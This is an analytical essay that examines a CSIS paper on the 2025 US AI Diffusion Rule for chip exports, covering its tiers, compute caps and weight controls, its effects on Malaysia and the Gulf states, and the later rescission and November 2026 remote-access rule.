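# The CSIS paper "The AI Diffusion Framework" and the 2025 US rule on AI chip exports

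## The paper, the rule and its three country tiers

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on the export of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Earlier chip controls targeted China and a limited set of other countries. The new rule required a license for exports to every country, but eased that requirement for close allies and limited how much computing power most other countries could buy.

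In February 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a 15-page assessment by Barath Harithas, a senior fellow in its economics program. CSIS takes no policy positions, so the views are his. Harithas (2025) works mainly from other people's data. The figures on data centers and chip conversions come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, those on hardware trends from the research group Epoch AI, and the comparison of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's from an article by Chris Miller for the American Enterprise Institute.

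Harithas argues that the rule could work at first but undermine itself over time. Countries outside the circle of close allies would have to get most of their advanced computing from American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google) or from smaller cloud firms in allied countries. After a few years, leaving those suppliers would cost too much, which the paper calls lock-in. But a country that the United States openly keeps a generation behind the frontier would always have a reason to look for alternatives. Harithas expects "strategic drift" rather than open rebellion or a rapid turn to China. These countries would build a modest computing industry of their own and rely on open-source models, many of them Chinese, until Washington had lost much of the control it wanted. To prevent this, Harithas proposes that the United States create an intermediate tier for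 countries with large data center investments, compete harder in open-source AI, and modernize its enforcement.

### How the rule worked

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. A government or terrorist group that wants such a model must therefore either get the chips to train one or get hold of a finished model. BIS wanted to restrict both. The harmful uses it listed included help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, military decision-making and mass surveillance. It began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022 and added more countries a year later, but Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips where no restriction applied. BIS concluded that it needed to see transactions everywhere.

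The license requirement applied to chips above a certain total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold was 4,800. The rule covered the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip at the time, which has a TPP of roughly 15,800 by Harithas's conversion.

What happened next depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's parent company had its headquarters. The three country groups soon became known as tiers:

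- Tier 1 consisted of 18 partners of the United States. Six were outside Europe (Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) and twelve in it (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). Companies from these countries could buy chips there without a license once they had certified that they would meet certain conditions. One was that they would not rent out enough computing for a customer from outside the group to train a frontier model.
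- Tier 2 was everywhere else outside Tier 3. BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached a fixed allocation, about 50,000 H100 equivalents through 2027, and refuse them afterwards.
- Tier 3 consisted of the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, together with Macau. BIS left its existing near-ban on sales to them in place.

Much of the rule's complexity came from the ways buyers could import chips outside the Tier 2 allocation. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license if the exporter shipped directly to the buyer and filed the required paperwork with BIS. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, so a firm could not raise its limit by setting up subsidiaries.

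Bigger buyers could apply to become validated end users, so that BIS and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy would vet the company once instead of reviewing each order. A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in the United States or a Tier 1 country. A single approval let it build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3 if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and Tier 1 countries and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

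A company from a Tier 2 country could become a national validated end user, but its approval covered only one named country. BIS gave each approved company its own ceiling, which rose in steps to about 320,000 H100 equivalents in 2027. The company's chips did not count against the country's allocation.

The rule's other new control covered model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. Someone who steals them can run the model, remove its safeguards more easily and send copies anywhere. BIS required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The same requirement applied to models that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. BIS would deny license applications for buyers from outside Tier 1 by default. Open-weight models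 were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. Using a frontier model through an app or a programming interface needed no new permission.

### Why each country landed where it did

Harithas describes Tier 1 as a mixture of intelligence partners, close Western allies and semiconductor powers. The tier excludes Greece and Portugal, though both are NATO members. It also excludes Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, despite their strong support for US security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Harithas infers that Washington applied an unofficial "secondary filter", favoring partners whose re-export controls and enforcement mirror its own and leaving out friendly governments that seemed to lack the capacity, rigor or willingness to enforce the rules strictly.

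BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1 in the preamble to the rule. The first, which is close to the one Harithas infers, was that the government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology to buyers who are not allowed to have it. The second, which does not appear in the paper, was an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to advance the security and foreign policy interests they share with the United States. BIS gave no country-by-country reasons, so the rule does not show whether Poland fell short on enforcement, on its AI industry or on both. For a small country such as Estonia, the second criterion looks like at least as good an explanation as the first.

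The rule sets no criteria for Tier 2. BIS defined the group as "all other destinations", which is the formal reason India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland shared a category with Yemen. Harithas offers plausible guesses about the political reasons each country missed Tier 1. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates invest heavily in AI but are outside Western intelligence sharing, India has a tradition of nonalignment and Switzerland one of neutrality, and Washington regarded parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe as diversion risks.

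The rule set the same default allocation for every Tier 2 country, whatever its size or plans. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could at most double that allocation.

### Caps as a way to shrink the surplus

The rule caps sales to friendly countries, even though the worry is China, because US officials cannot watch every data center in the world. Harithas calls the caps "an admission of the practical limits of enforcement". With less computing power in circulation, smugglers and front companies have less to pass on, and the large purchases that remain go through vetted companies that officials can audit.

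BIS agreed that the country allocations would limit the risk of diversion and encourage companies to seek validated status, but it did not present this as an admission of weakness. It said worldwide licensing would help the government see where chips were, who had them and what they were for. Its main argument for limiting quantities, however, was that clusters large enough to train the most advanced models should be located only in places with a low risk of theft or misuse.

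The small-order exception fits this second argument much better than the first. It let each buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year outside the country's allocation, with no limit on the number of buyers in a country. Even with the certificates and notifications involved, this would considerably weaken a policy meant to eliminate the surplus, but it would hardly affect one meant to prevent very large clusters. Harithas's explanation is probably partly right, but it makes the caps sound more like an anti-smuggling measure than the text of the rule supports.

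### Did the rule aim to keep Tier 2 a generation behind?

The argument about drift depends heavily on one claim about the rule's intent. Harithas writes that the rule's "stated objective" was to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, and that the rule defined this frontier as 10^26 FLOP, ten times the computation used to train models such as GPT-4.

The rule's text does describe a one-generation lag, though not where the paper places it. The 10^26 FLOP threshold determined which model weights needed a license. BIS chose it because smaller models were already stored all over the world, which made controls on them pointless, and because government experts expected the next generation to be markedly more dangerous. The lag appears in BIS's explanation of the ceilings for national validated end users. BIS wrote that these ceilings represent clusters "approximately 12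 months, or one generation, behind" the size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. It also wrote that buyers under the ordinary country allocations would be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Harithas was therefore right that BIS intended a lag.

But the lag was narrower than the paper suggests. BIS held back the ability of local companies in Tier 2 countries to train frontier models on their own machines. The ceiling applied to each company separately in each country, so several approved companies could operate side by side, and American hyperscalers could build there as well. Residents could use the newest American models over the internet. The rule even allowed Tier 1 companies to keep frontier model weights in Tier 2 data centers that met its security requirements. Harithas mistakenly writes that the exemption for weights applies only when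 the destination is a Tier 1 country.

BIS also defended the delay on safety grounds, saying that staged diffusion would leave time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the most powerful weights and clusters spread. This does not refute Harithas's point about how the arrangement would look to governments such as India's or Saudi Arabia's, which could resent a ceiling whatever the reason for it. But it does mean that the paper's starkest phrase, that countries were being told "you are not allowed to try", overstates what the rule prohibited.

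Other analysts at the time disagreed more about the method than the goal. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* called the framework well-intended but "already stale" and warned, much as Harithas does, that Chinese companies could offer cheap and unrestricted AI to countries frustrated by American policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense policy think tank, was more sympathetic. CNAS (2025) described computing power as America's "most defensible advantage" in AI and urged the government to preserve the lead, fight chip smuggling and stop competitors from overtaking the United States while still letting AI spread. Harithas shares the concern about smuggling but worries most that other countries will lose patience, whereas CNAS worries most about the size of the lead over China.

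### What became of the rule

BIS had given companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so the Tier 2 allocations never constrained anyone in practice. The announcement called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as also calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". BIS promised a much simpler replacement and, with the announcement, released three guidance documents on other chip controls, including one on Huawei's Ascend chips.

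The rule legally remained in place. The department had only said that it would rescind it, and the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although CNAS (2025) described the rule as "now rescinded" in July 2025. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the May announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote it down.

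GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of May 12, 2026, treats Commerce's announced plan to rescind the regulation separately from its announced refusal to enforce it. GAO found that the planned rescission was only the start of a process, so there was nothing yet to review. The refusal to enforce, however, was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce had replied that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because the instruction to staff was final, covered every company subject to the regulation and suspended obligations that would otherwise have applied. It also cited Commerce's own description of the policy as having a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal matter.

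GAO's decision did not address whether the AI Diffusion Rule was good policy. The law firm Pillsbury concluded from the decision that the rule remained in effect and that no legally valid act had excused anyone from complying with it. The officials responsible for the rule, however, had orders to ignore it.

In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that its published agenda had described as rescinding portions of the framework, but it withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the license exception for Tier 1 was still in the federal code in August. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the formal repeal came in November 2026.

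Harithas forecast that the Trump administration would "more likely than not" embrace the rule and expand it, because it fitted the broader effort to contain China, suited an "America First" approach, and would provide useful leverage in negotiations with Tier 2 governments. The administration abandoned the rule about three months later. Harithas expressed only modest confidence, so one wrong forecast proves little, but the reasoning is more of a problem. Harithas took "America First" to favor tight control over who gets American chips, while the officials in charge saw the rule as a burden on the American companies that sell them.

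A more cautious version of the forecast was more accurate. On January 30, 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn told its clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that the rule came from "policy drivers that will continue to motivate Trump Administration officials", but it did not predict that the rule itself would grow. The concern about diversion outlasted the framework. The November 2026 rule introduced new license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia, because of that concern, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

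## The compute caps and the case of Malaysia

BIS set the caps in TPP, which is hard to relate to the size of a data center, so Harithas converts them into Nvidia H100s. At about 15,831 TPP per chip, the country allocation of 790 million TPP equals 49,901 H100s, and the 26.9 million TPP that a buyer could import without a license equals 1,699. The conversions are correct, but Harithas is less precise about whom each limit applied to, and the caps were looser than "50,000 chips per country" suggests.

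| Limit | Size in H100 equivalents | Who had to stay within it |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | 49,901 through 2027 | All buyers in the country that needed an ordinary license, taken together |
| Low-volume exception | 1,699 per calendar year | Each buyer, counted by ultimate parent company |
| National validated end user | About 100,000 at the end of 2025, rising to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 in 2027 | Each approved company, separately in each country |
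| Universal validated end user | No more than 25 percent of the company's AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in one Tier 2 country | Each approved company, whether American or from another Tier 1 country |
| Extra condition for American universal validated end users | At least 50 percent of the company's AI computing power in the United States | Companies with US headquarters only |

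The 320,000 figure was thus a limit for one company in one country, in addition to the country allocation. Chips belonging to universal validated end users would not have counted against that allocation either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to count only the chips it had licensed individually.

Governments that gave Washington security assurances could double their country's allocation to 100,000 chips, according to *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet released with the rule. The agreements would cover export controls, clean energy and technology security. The company ceilings did not double. Harithas discusses validated status as the way to get more chips but does not mention the doubling, an omission that matters for his main recommendation.

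He also overstates how tight two smaller limits were. The low-volume allowance renewed every calendar year, so a single buyer could have imported about 5,100 H100s over three years. Chips that failed, moved abroad or changed hands stopped counting toward a country's allocation, so, contrary to what he writes, a country that had used up its allocation was not necessarily shut out until after 2027.

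Harithas cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in Tier 1 as a whole. On average, the industry already met the 50 and 75 percent conditions. The 7 percent limit was the one likely to change a company's plans, and it mattered most to a company that had invested heavily in a single Tier 2 country.

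### How 50,000 chips become 6,373

Harithas argues that the caps would shrink as chips improved. He starts from 50,000 H100s, which is about 792 million TPP, and divides by the TPP of each newer chip:

- Nvidia's B200, at 36,000 TPP, gives 21,987 chips.
- The GB300, at 60,000 TPP, gives 13,192 chips.
- A typical chip of 2027 gives about 6,373. Here Harithas uses Epoch AI's finding that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years and applies about two years of that growth to the GB300.

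The arithmetic is correct, but the permitted TPP is the same in every line. A country with 21,987 B200s can do as much work as one with 50,000 H100s. Harithas concludes that the limits "become more restrictive" and reduce the computing power available to Tier 2 countries. This is wrong if it means they would have less computing power in 2027 than in 2025.

The country allocation would have shrunk relative to the clusters that train leading models, and the rule's own ceilings are a better measure of this than the chip counts. BIS expected those clusters to grow quickly, so it raised the ceiling for a national validated end user eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027, but it left the country allocation flat. The whole country allocation was half of what one validated company could own at the end of 2025, and it would have been less than a sixth by 2027.

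A buyer that used its allocation on GB300s would get less 8-bit computing power than one that used it on H100s. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and TPP multiplies speed by bit length so that the two effects roughly cancel. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same at both lengths. The GB300's 60,000 TPP is based on 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly to run finished models. On 8-bit numbers, which are common in training, Nvidia rates it at about 5,000 trillion, or 40,000 TPP. BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, so the 4-bit speed would count against a buyer's allocation even if the buyer had no use for it.

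For 8-bit training, 13,192 GB300s therefore deliver about two thirds of the compute of 50,000 H100s. Matching the H100s would take about 19,800 GB300s. This version of the shrinking argument is stronger than the paper's, but it depends on how Nvidia designs its chips and would weaken if developers learned to train mostly in 4-bit arithmetic.

### Was the allocation too small for a 10^26 FLOP model?

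Because open-weight models were exempt, a Tier 2 developer could in principle avoid the weight controls by releasing its model openly. Harithas doubts that this would help at the frontier, because he expects Tier 2 countries to lack the domestic computing power to train a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Developers there would have to rent it from a cloud company, which might refuse because no developer can prove before training that it will publish the model.

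A rough calculation, which comes from neither Harithas nor BIS, suggests otherwise. Suppose that a country puts its entire allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster and trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, meaning that the chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed. The cluster then performs

50,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations per second,

and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 5.1 million seconds, or 58 days. That is an ordinary length for a large training run. A national validated end user with 100,000 H100s would need about a month. A company relying on one year's low-volume purchases would need almost five years, so BIS had good reason to regard that exception as harmless.

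The weakest part of this estimate is its assumption of a single cluster. BIS would have approved licenses order by order, and chips bought by a hospital network or a bank would have counted against the same allocation. But Harithas predicts that governments would take control of the allocation and direct it to national AI projects, which would make one large cluster realistic. His doubt is better founded if it concerns the frontier of 2027 rather than the fixed figure of 10^26, since BIS expected leading developers to have far larger machines by then.

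Harithas's comparisons with real systems also give the wrong impression of how large the caps were. He describes 50,000 H100s as more than double the computing power used to train GPT-4, which was trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. That is double the number of chips, but an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so the cluster would have been roughly six times as powerful. He overstates the larger figure, writing that 100,000 H100s is three times the capacity of Colossus, the xAI supercomputer in Memphis that was the largest American cluster in 2024. According to the Tom's Hardware article he links to, Colossus itself had 100,000 H100s, so the ceiling for the end of 2025 would have let a validated company match it. The ratio of three fits the 320,000 ceiling for 2027, so he may have attached it to the wrong number.

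### Malaysia's empty halls

Harithas names Malaysia as the country with the most to lose. According to the SemiAnalysis figures he uses, its data center capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023 and on course for about 3,500 megawatts by 2027. It would have been the third-largest data center country by 2026, behind the United States and China. Developers had designed nearly half of the 2027 capacity for the newest Nvidia hardware, with liquid cooling and up to 130 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL had a $4.3 billion partnership to build supercomputers and AI cloud services there.

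Data center owners rent out power and space, so a rough estimate of the caps in megawatts is also useful. Nvidia puts 72 GB300s in a rack that draws around 130 kilowatts. Malaysia's country allocation, if spent on GB300s, would have filled about 183 racks and used 24 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the roughly 1,700 megawatts that developers were preparing for such chips. A government agreement would have raised this to 48 megawatts. A national validated end user at its 2027 ceiling would have used about 150 megawatts, so it would have taken about eleven of them to use the capacity being prepared.

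The shrinking argument holds here. The same allocation in H100s would have needed about 70 megawatts. A better chip does more computation per watt, which benefits whoever trains the model, but under a fixed cap on total processing performance (TPP) it leaves the data center's owner with more empty racks.

The rule would have treated Malaysia's data center tenants very differently from one another. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, was due to lease 628 megawatts by 2027, close to a fifth of the projected total. DayOne, a data center company formerly called GDS, was adding 415 megawatts by 2026 and leasing much of it to ByteDance, so the two figures overlap. Because ByteDance is headquartered in China, it could not have become a validated end user, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to any license for chips that ByteDance wanted to own. It could have rented computing power from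 another company that owned the chips, but the caps would have limited how many chips that company could buy.

Oracle, by contrast, qualified for universal status, but it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and Harithas thought this would probably take it over the 7 percent limit. BIS measured the limit in TPP rather than dollars, so the investment figure alone is not enough to determine whether Oracle would have exceeded it. If chips made up the same share of spending everywhere, Oracle would have needed about $93 billion of comparable investment worldwide to stay within the limit. Harithas notes that Oracle could have made room by expanding in Tier 1 countries, at great expense.

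The paper's most specific account of how the rule would have created dependence on American companies concerns the approval delay. Developers borrow heavily to build these facilities and count on tenants arriving quickly to cover the loan payments. A local operator would have had to apply for national validated status, ideally after its government had reached an understanding with Washington, and wait for four US agencies to agree. It would also have had to show that it did not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment. Loan payments would come due during the wait, and filling the halls with older chips would waste the expensive cooling and power systems. So the owner would lease to an American hyperscaler that already had universal status and could, in Harithas's words, "deploy immediately".

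The hyperscaler would have been slower than that, because BIS required a universal validated end user to give 180 days' notice before any chips went to a new data center. Its advantage over a local applicant was certainty. BIS said it would decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, as appropriate, but set no comparable target for national ones. Once approved, the hyperscaler would have known that chips could arrive in six months, while the local applicant would not have known when or whether they would arrive. That difference may have been enough to sway a lender, so the argument still holds in a weaker form.

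The 7 percent limit would also have restricted how much hyperscalers could help Malaysian landlords, since each company could place only that share of its own computing power in the country. The White House expected the limit to allow hundreds of thousands of chips per company in each country, so a few large American firms together could have taken up much of the space. Oracle, which had the biggest plans for Malaysia, probably could not have taken much more.

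BIS never applied the caps, so none of this happened. The record of Malaysia's data center industry since May 2025 therefore can't show whether Harithas's forecast was right.

### The rule of November 2026

Dropping the framework caused a problem in Malaysia. Since 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. The Diffusion Rule narrowed that requirement to less powerful chips because its new worldwide license requirement covered the rest. When Commerce announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, companies could reasonably ask whether any rule still covered the most powerful chips. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported a dispute over whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had used overseas subsidiaries to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required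 licenses. BIS responded on May 31, 2026, with guidance that the older requirement still applied, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can still rent one over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, is mainly an attempt to control this. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

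Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s (fewer than three full racks). Data centers networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer across them. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports.

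BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on shopping sites and social media. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main product is a video feed. Computing power used to rank TikTok videos would be exempt, but the exemption would not apply if the same machines were training a general-purpose model. A Malaysian data center operator may therefore have to know who its largest customer is and what that customer is using the machines for.

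BIS now requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Commerce also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

The 2026 rule is much better aimed at China than the Diffusion Rule was. The country allocation limited everyone's purchases to make large clusters and smuggling less likely. The remote-access control restricts who uses the chips, and it would apply to a ByteDance lease in a Tier 1 country just as it would to one in Malaysia. But it requires more work from data center operators, who must investigate who owns their customers, and from the officials who check the operators. Harithas saw the old caps as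 an admission that Washington could not police every data center, whereas the 2026 rule relies on Washington being able to police many of them.

The change could help or hurt a Malaysian company such as YTL. The company no longer faces a numerical ceiling, but it has lost both the right to import 1,699 H100s a year without a license and the presumption that BIS would approve orders within the country allocation. The effect depends on how generously BIS grants licenses, and the rule is only a few weeks old.

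American companies are clearly better off, since they need no license for Malaysia and no longer have to observe the 7 percent limit. Japanese or British cloud companies, which could have obtained universal status under the old rule, get no such exemption in the five countries. If anything, the new rule strengthens the pressure Harithas described on owners of empty data centers to choose American tenants over local ones, which have to wait for approval from Washington.

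### A Tier 2A, or its opposite

To keep countries like Malaysia from turning away from the United States, Harithas proposed a "Tier 2A" for countries whose large AI investments risked going unused. They would get higher country allocations and faster approval for national validated end users in return for enforcing export controls more strictly. He also suggested revising the TPP limits every year so that these countries would not fall further behind the frontier.

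Part of this was already in the rule. BIS had created a list, initially empty, of governments whose security assurances qualified them for a larger allocation, and it planned to review allocations annually for the years after 2027. Harithas would have added faster approval and, presumably, much more than a doubling of the allocation, since 48 megawatts' worth of chips would have done little for a country preparing 1,700 megawatts. He doesn't say how large the new allocation should be or what standard of enforcement a country would have to meet, so it is hard to judge how much the proposal would have weakened security.

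The choice of countries is the larger difficulty. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil are among the countries that Harithas expected the Diffusion Rule to hurt most, and among the five that BIS singled out for stricter treatment in November 2026. India, which he ranked second after Malaysia, is the main exception, and he had noted that its data centers were more closely tied to American hyperscalers. The overlap is unsurprising, because Chinese companies can find room in a country with a lot of AI capacity that American companies have not claimed, as ByteDance did in Malaysia and Tencent in Indonesia. Harithas saw this capacity as a reason to offer better terms before the investment went to waste, but BIS saw a diversion risk in many of the same countries and created a middle tier with worse terms.

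## The Gulf states: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Before the Diffusion Rule, companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia already needed a US license to buy advanced chips, unlike companies in Malaysia. According to Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*, BIS extended its license requirement in 2023 beyond China and Macau to three wider country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5. Both Gulf states were in D:4, which covers countries that raise missile technology concerns. The new rule would have loosened this restriction for them, so Harithas lists parts of the Middle East among the Tier 2 places that might gain from it.

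He says Gulf buyers could now get chips "without a license" through the low-volume exception or the country allocation, but orders within the allocation still needed a license. Validated end-user status was not entirely new, since the Bureau of Industry and Security had opened it to data centers in October 2024 with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

Harithas expected the UAE to welcome the clarity and to be well placed for national validated end user status. He cites its memorandum of understanding with Washington and the months it spent negotiating a partnership between Microsoft and G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper based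 on dozens of interviews, notes that G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment (Winter-Levy, 2024). A national applicant would have had to show much the same independence from Chinese suppliers, so Harithas's expectation was reasonable.

### Small plans, large ambitions

The Gulf's confirmed data center capacity through 2027 was small. G42 and its data center subsidiary Khazna planned 406 megawatts across 13 campuses. The SemiAnalysis data showed much larger longer-term plans, with a 5-gigawatt pipeline for G42 and Khazna across the Middle East and a possible 3 gigawatts for Google near King Salman Energy Park in Saudi Arabia. Harithas notes that builders had not started earthworks on most of the gigawatt-scale projects.

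At its 2027 ceiling, a national validated end user could have filled roughly 150 megawatts with AI chips. That is more than a third of the 406 megawatts G42 was about to build, not all of which was necessarily meant for AI chips, so the rule would have been fairly comfortable for G42's near-term plans. It would have been very tight for the 5 gigawatts G42 hoped to build later, since 150 megawatts is only 3 percent of that.

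Harithas names large energy reserves and state-backed capital with "near-limitless patience" as the Gulf's two advantages. A state-backed owner can afford to leave a data hall empty for longer, so this capital would have weakened the pressure from lenders that he expected to push Malaysian owners toward American tenants. Saudi Arabia was still using public money to fund AI infrastructure in November 2026, when Humain, the kingdom's AI company, and Infra, the state infrastructure fund, signed financing deals reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

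Harithas also predicts that the Gulf states would accept the rule in public and "bristle in private" at depending on Washington's goodwill. This is consistent with his forecast that the UAE would welcome the rule, because the UAE would have been better off than under the existing licensing system but still treated less favorably than France or Japan. That difference would have mattered more as the UAE's projects grew.

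Private resentment is almost impossible to check, but Winter-Levy offers some indirect evidence from before the rule. Microsoft was dismayed at how long it took to get licenses for the G42 partnership, and Emirati sources said that China was citing the delays as proof of American arrogance and unreliability. But these complaints were about slow, case-by-case licensing, so they support the forecast that the UAE would welcome a clearer procedure at least as strongly as the forecast that it would resent a cap.

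### The agreements of May 2025

Two days after Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, President Trump attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus is a single site, separate from the regional pipeline of the same size in Harithas's paper. G42 would build it, starting with 1 gigawatt, and American companies would operate the data centers. The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In return, the UAE promised strict measures against diversion and joint work on know-your-customer checks, which establish who is renting the machines.

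The Commerce Department did not specify the number of chips. Patel and colleagues reported an import quota of 500,000 top-end Nvidia chips a year, with 20 percent for G42 and the rest for American companies. If those were GB300s, G42's share alone would equal about 379,000 H100 equivalents a year. The diffusion rule would have capped a national validated end user at a cumulative total of 320,000 H100 equivalents in 2027.

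The Saudi agreement was part of a much broader package, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) presents mainly as Saudi investment in the United States. The AI part centered on Humain, which had just been created. Patel and colleagues reported that Humain planned 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems and 500 megawatts of AMD systems over five years, beginning with an order for 18,000 Nvidia GB300s. Amazon's cloud division signed a separate $5 billion agreement with Humain, and Oracle committed $14 billion to the kingdom over ten years.

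Harithas saw Gulf capital as money for building data centers in the Gulf. In 2025 the two governments also offered it to Washington in partial exchange for access to AI chips, a use he had not discussed. The UAE promised to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

### 35,000 chips each

The export licenses came six months after the May 2025 announcements, on November 19, 2025 (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, Bloomberg). G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the requirements, which it said BIS was still discussing with the companies.

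In the units of the old rule, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. Each company thus received more than two and a half times the allocation for a whole Tier 2 country, and a third more than a national validated end user could have had at the end of 2025. The limit for validated end users would have risen to 270,000 by the end of 2026, so a company that got no further approvals would have been better off under the Diffusion Rule if it had won validated status.

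The authorizations were also small compared with the plans. Racks holding 35,000 GB300s need about 63 megawatts, or 6 percent of the power capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus's first phase. G42's authorization was about a third of the annual share that Patel and colleagues had reported for the company. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) calls the sale modest and argues that it mattered because of the precedent it set.

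Saudi Arabia also obtained two political documents that week. One was a memorandum of understanding, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes as one of a set of agreements that built on the May visit. The other was a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership that covers "the supply of advanced semiconductors", as quoted by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf Arab states. Neither document changed Saudi Arabia's status under the export control regulations.

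### The UAE moves to Group A:5

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from Country Group D:4 and from D:3, the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns. The Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also added the country to Country Group A:5, whose members get the most generous license exceptions in the US system.

Press accounts described the change as making advanced chips license-free for the UAE, a description that Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects. BIS kept the license requirement for chips going to the UAE and exempted only the recipients it had approved:

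| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced chips under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed; state-owned companies and contractors do not share this status |
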